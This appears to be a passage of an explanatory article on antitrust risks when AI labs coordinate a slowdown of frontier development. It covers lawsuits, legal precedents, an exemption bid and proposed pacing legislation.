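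Four subscribers have already sued the labs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they say the coordination makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They agree that AI development should slow down but object to competitors arranging it privately. They will have to prove that an agreement exists, which is harder than showing that several executives publicly liked the same essay.

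Other lawyers think the labs have more freedom. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also thinks the law protects such agreements as ancillary restraints, meaning limits that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have offered to write safety protocols together and treated any delay as a side effect.

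Two cases against carmakers show why regulators are wary of that approach. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

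Some cooperation is clearly safer under antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies sharing technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to break the law, as long as they didn't discuss prices, output or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this policy as a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, but not for agreeing on release dates. Rivals are also allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict them all.

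The labs have also approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, used "moat-digging" to describe the combination of new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Altman has said the labs don't need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety.

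Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption but would welcome official guidance. One expert on the business lobby's panel recalled a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 (Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026)). Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but this often takes months, according to Just Security.

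A law that imposed the slowdown would avoid most of these problems. It could leave the labs free to compete on price and quality, and an expiry date would force Congress to reconsider it. Amodei (2026) moved in this direction in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. Like any safety standard, such a law could still protect the incumbents from newcomers. Trump has ruled out tighter rules, so for now a binding slowdown would have to rest on a private agreement, which carries the greatest antitrust risk.
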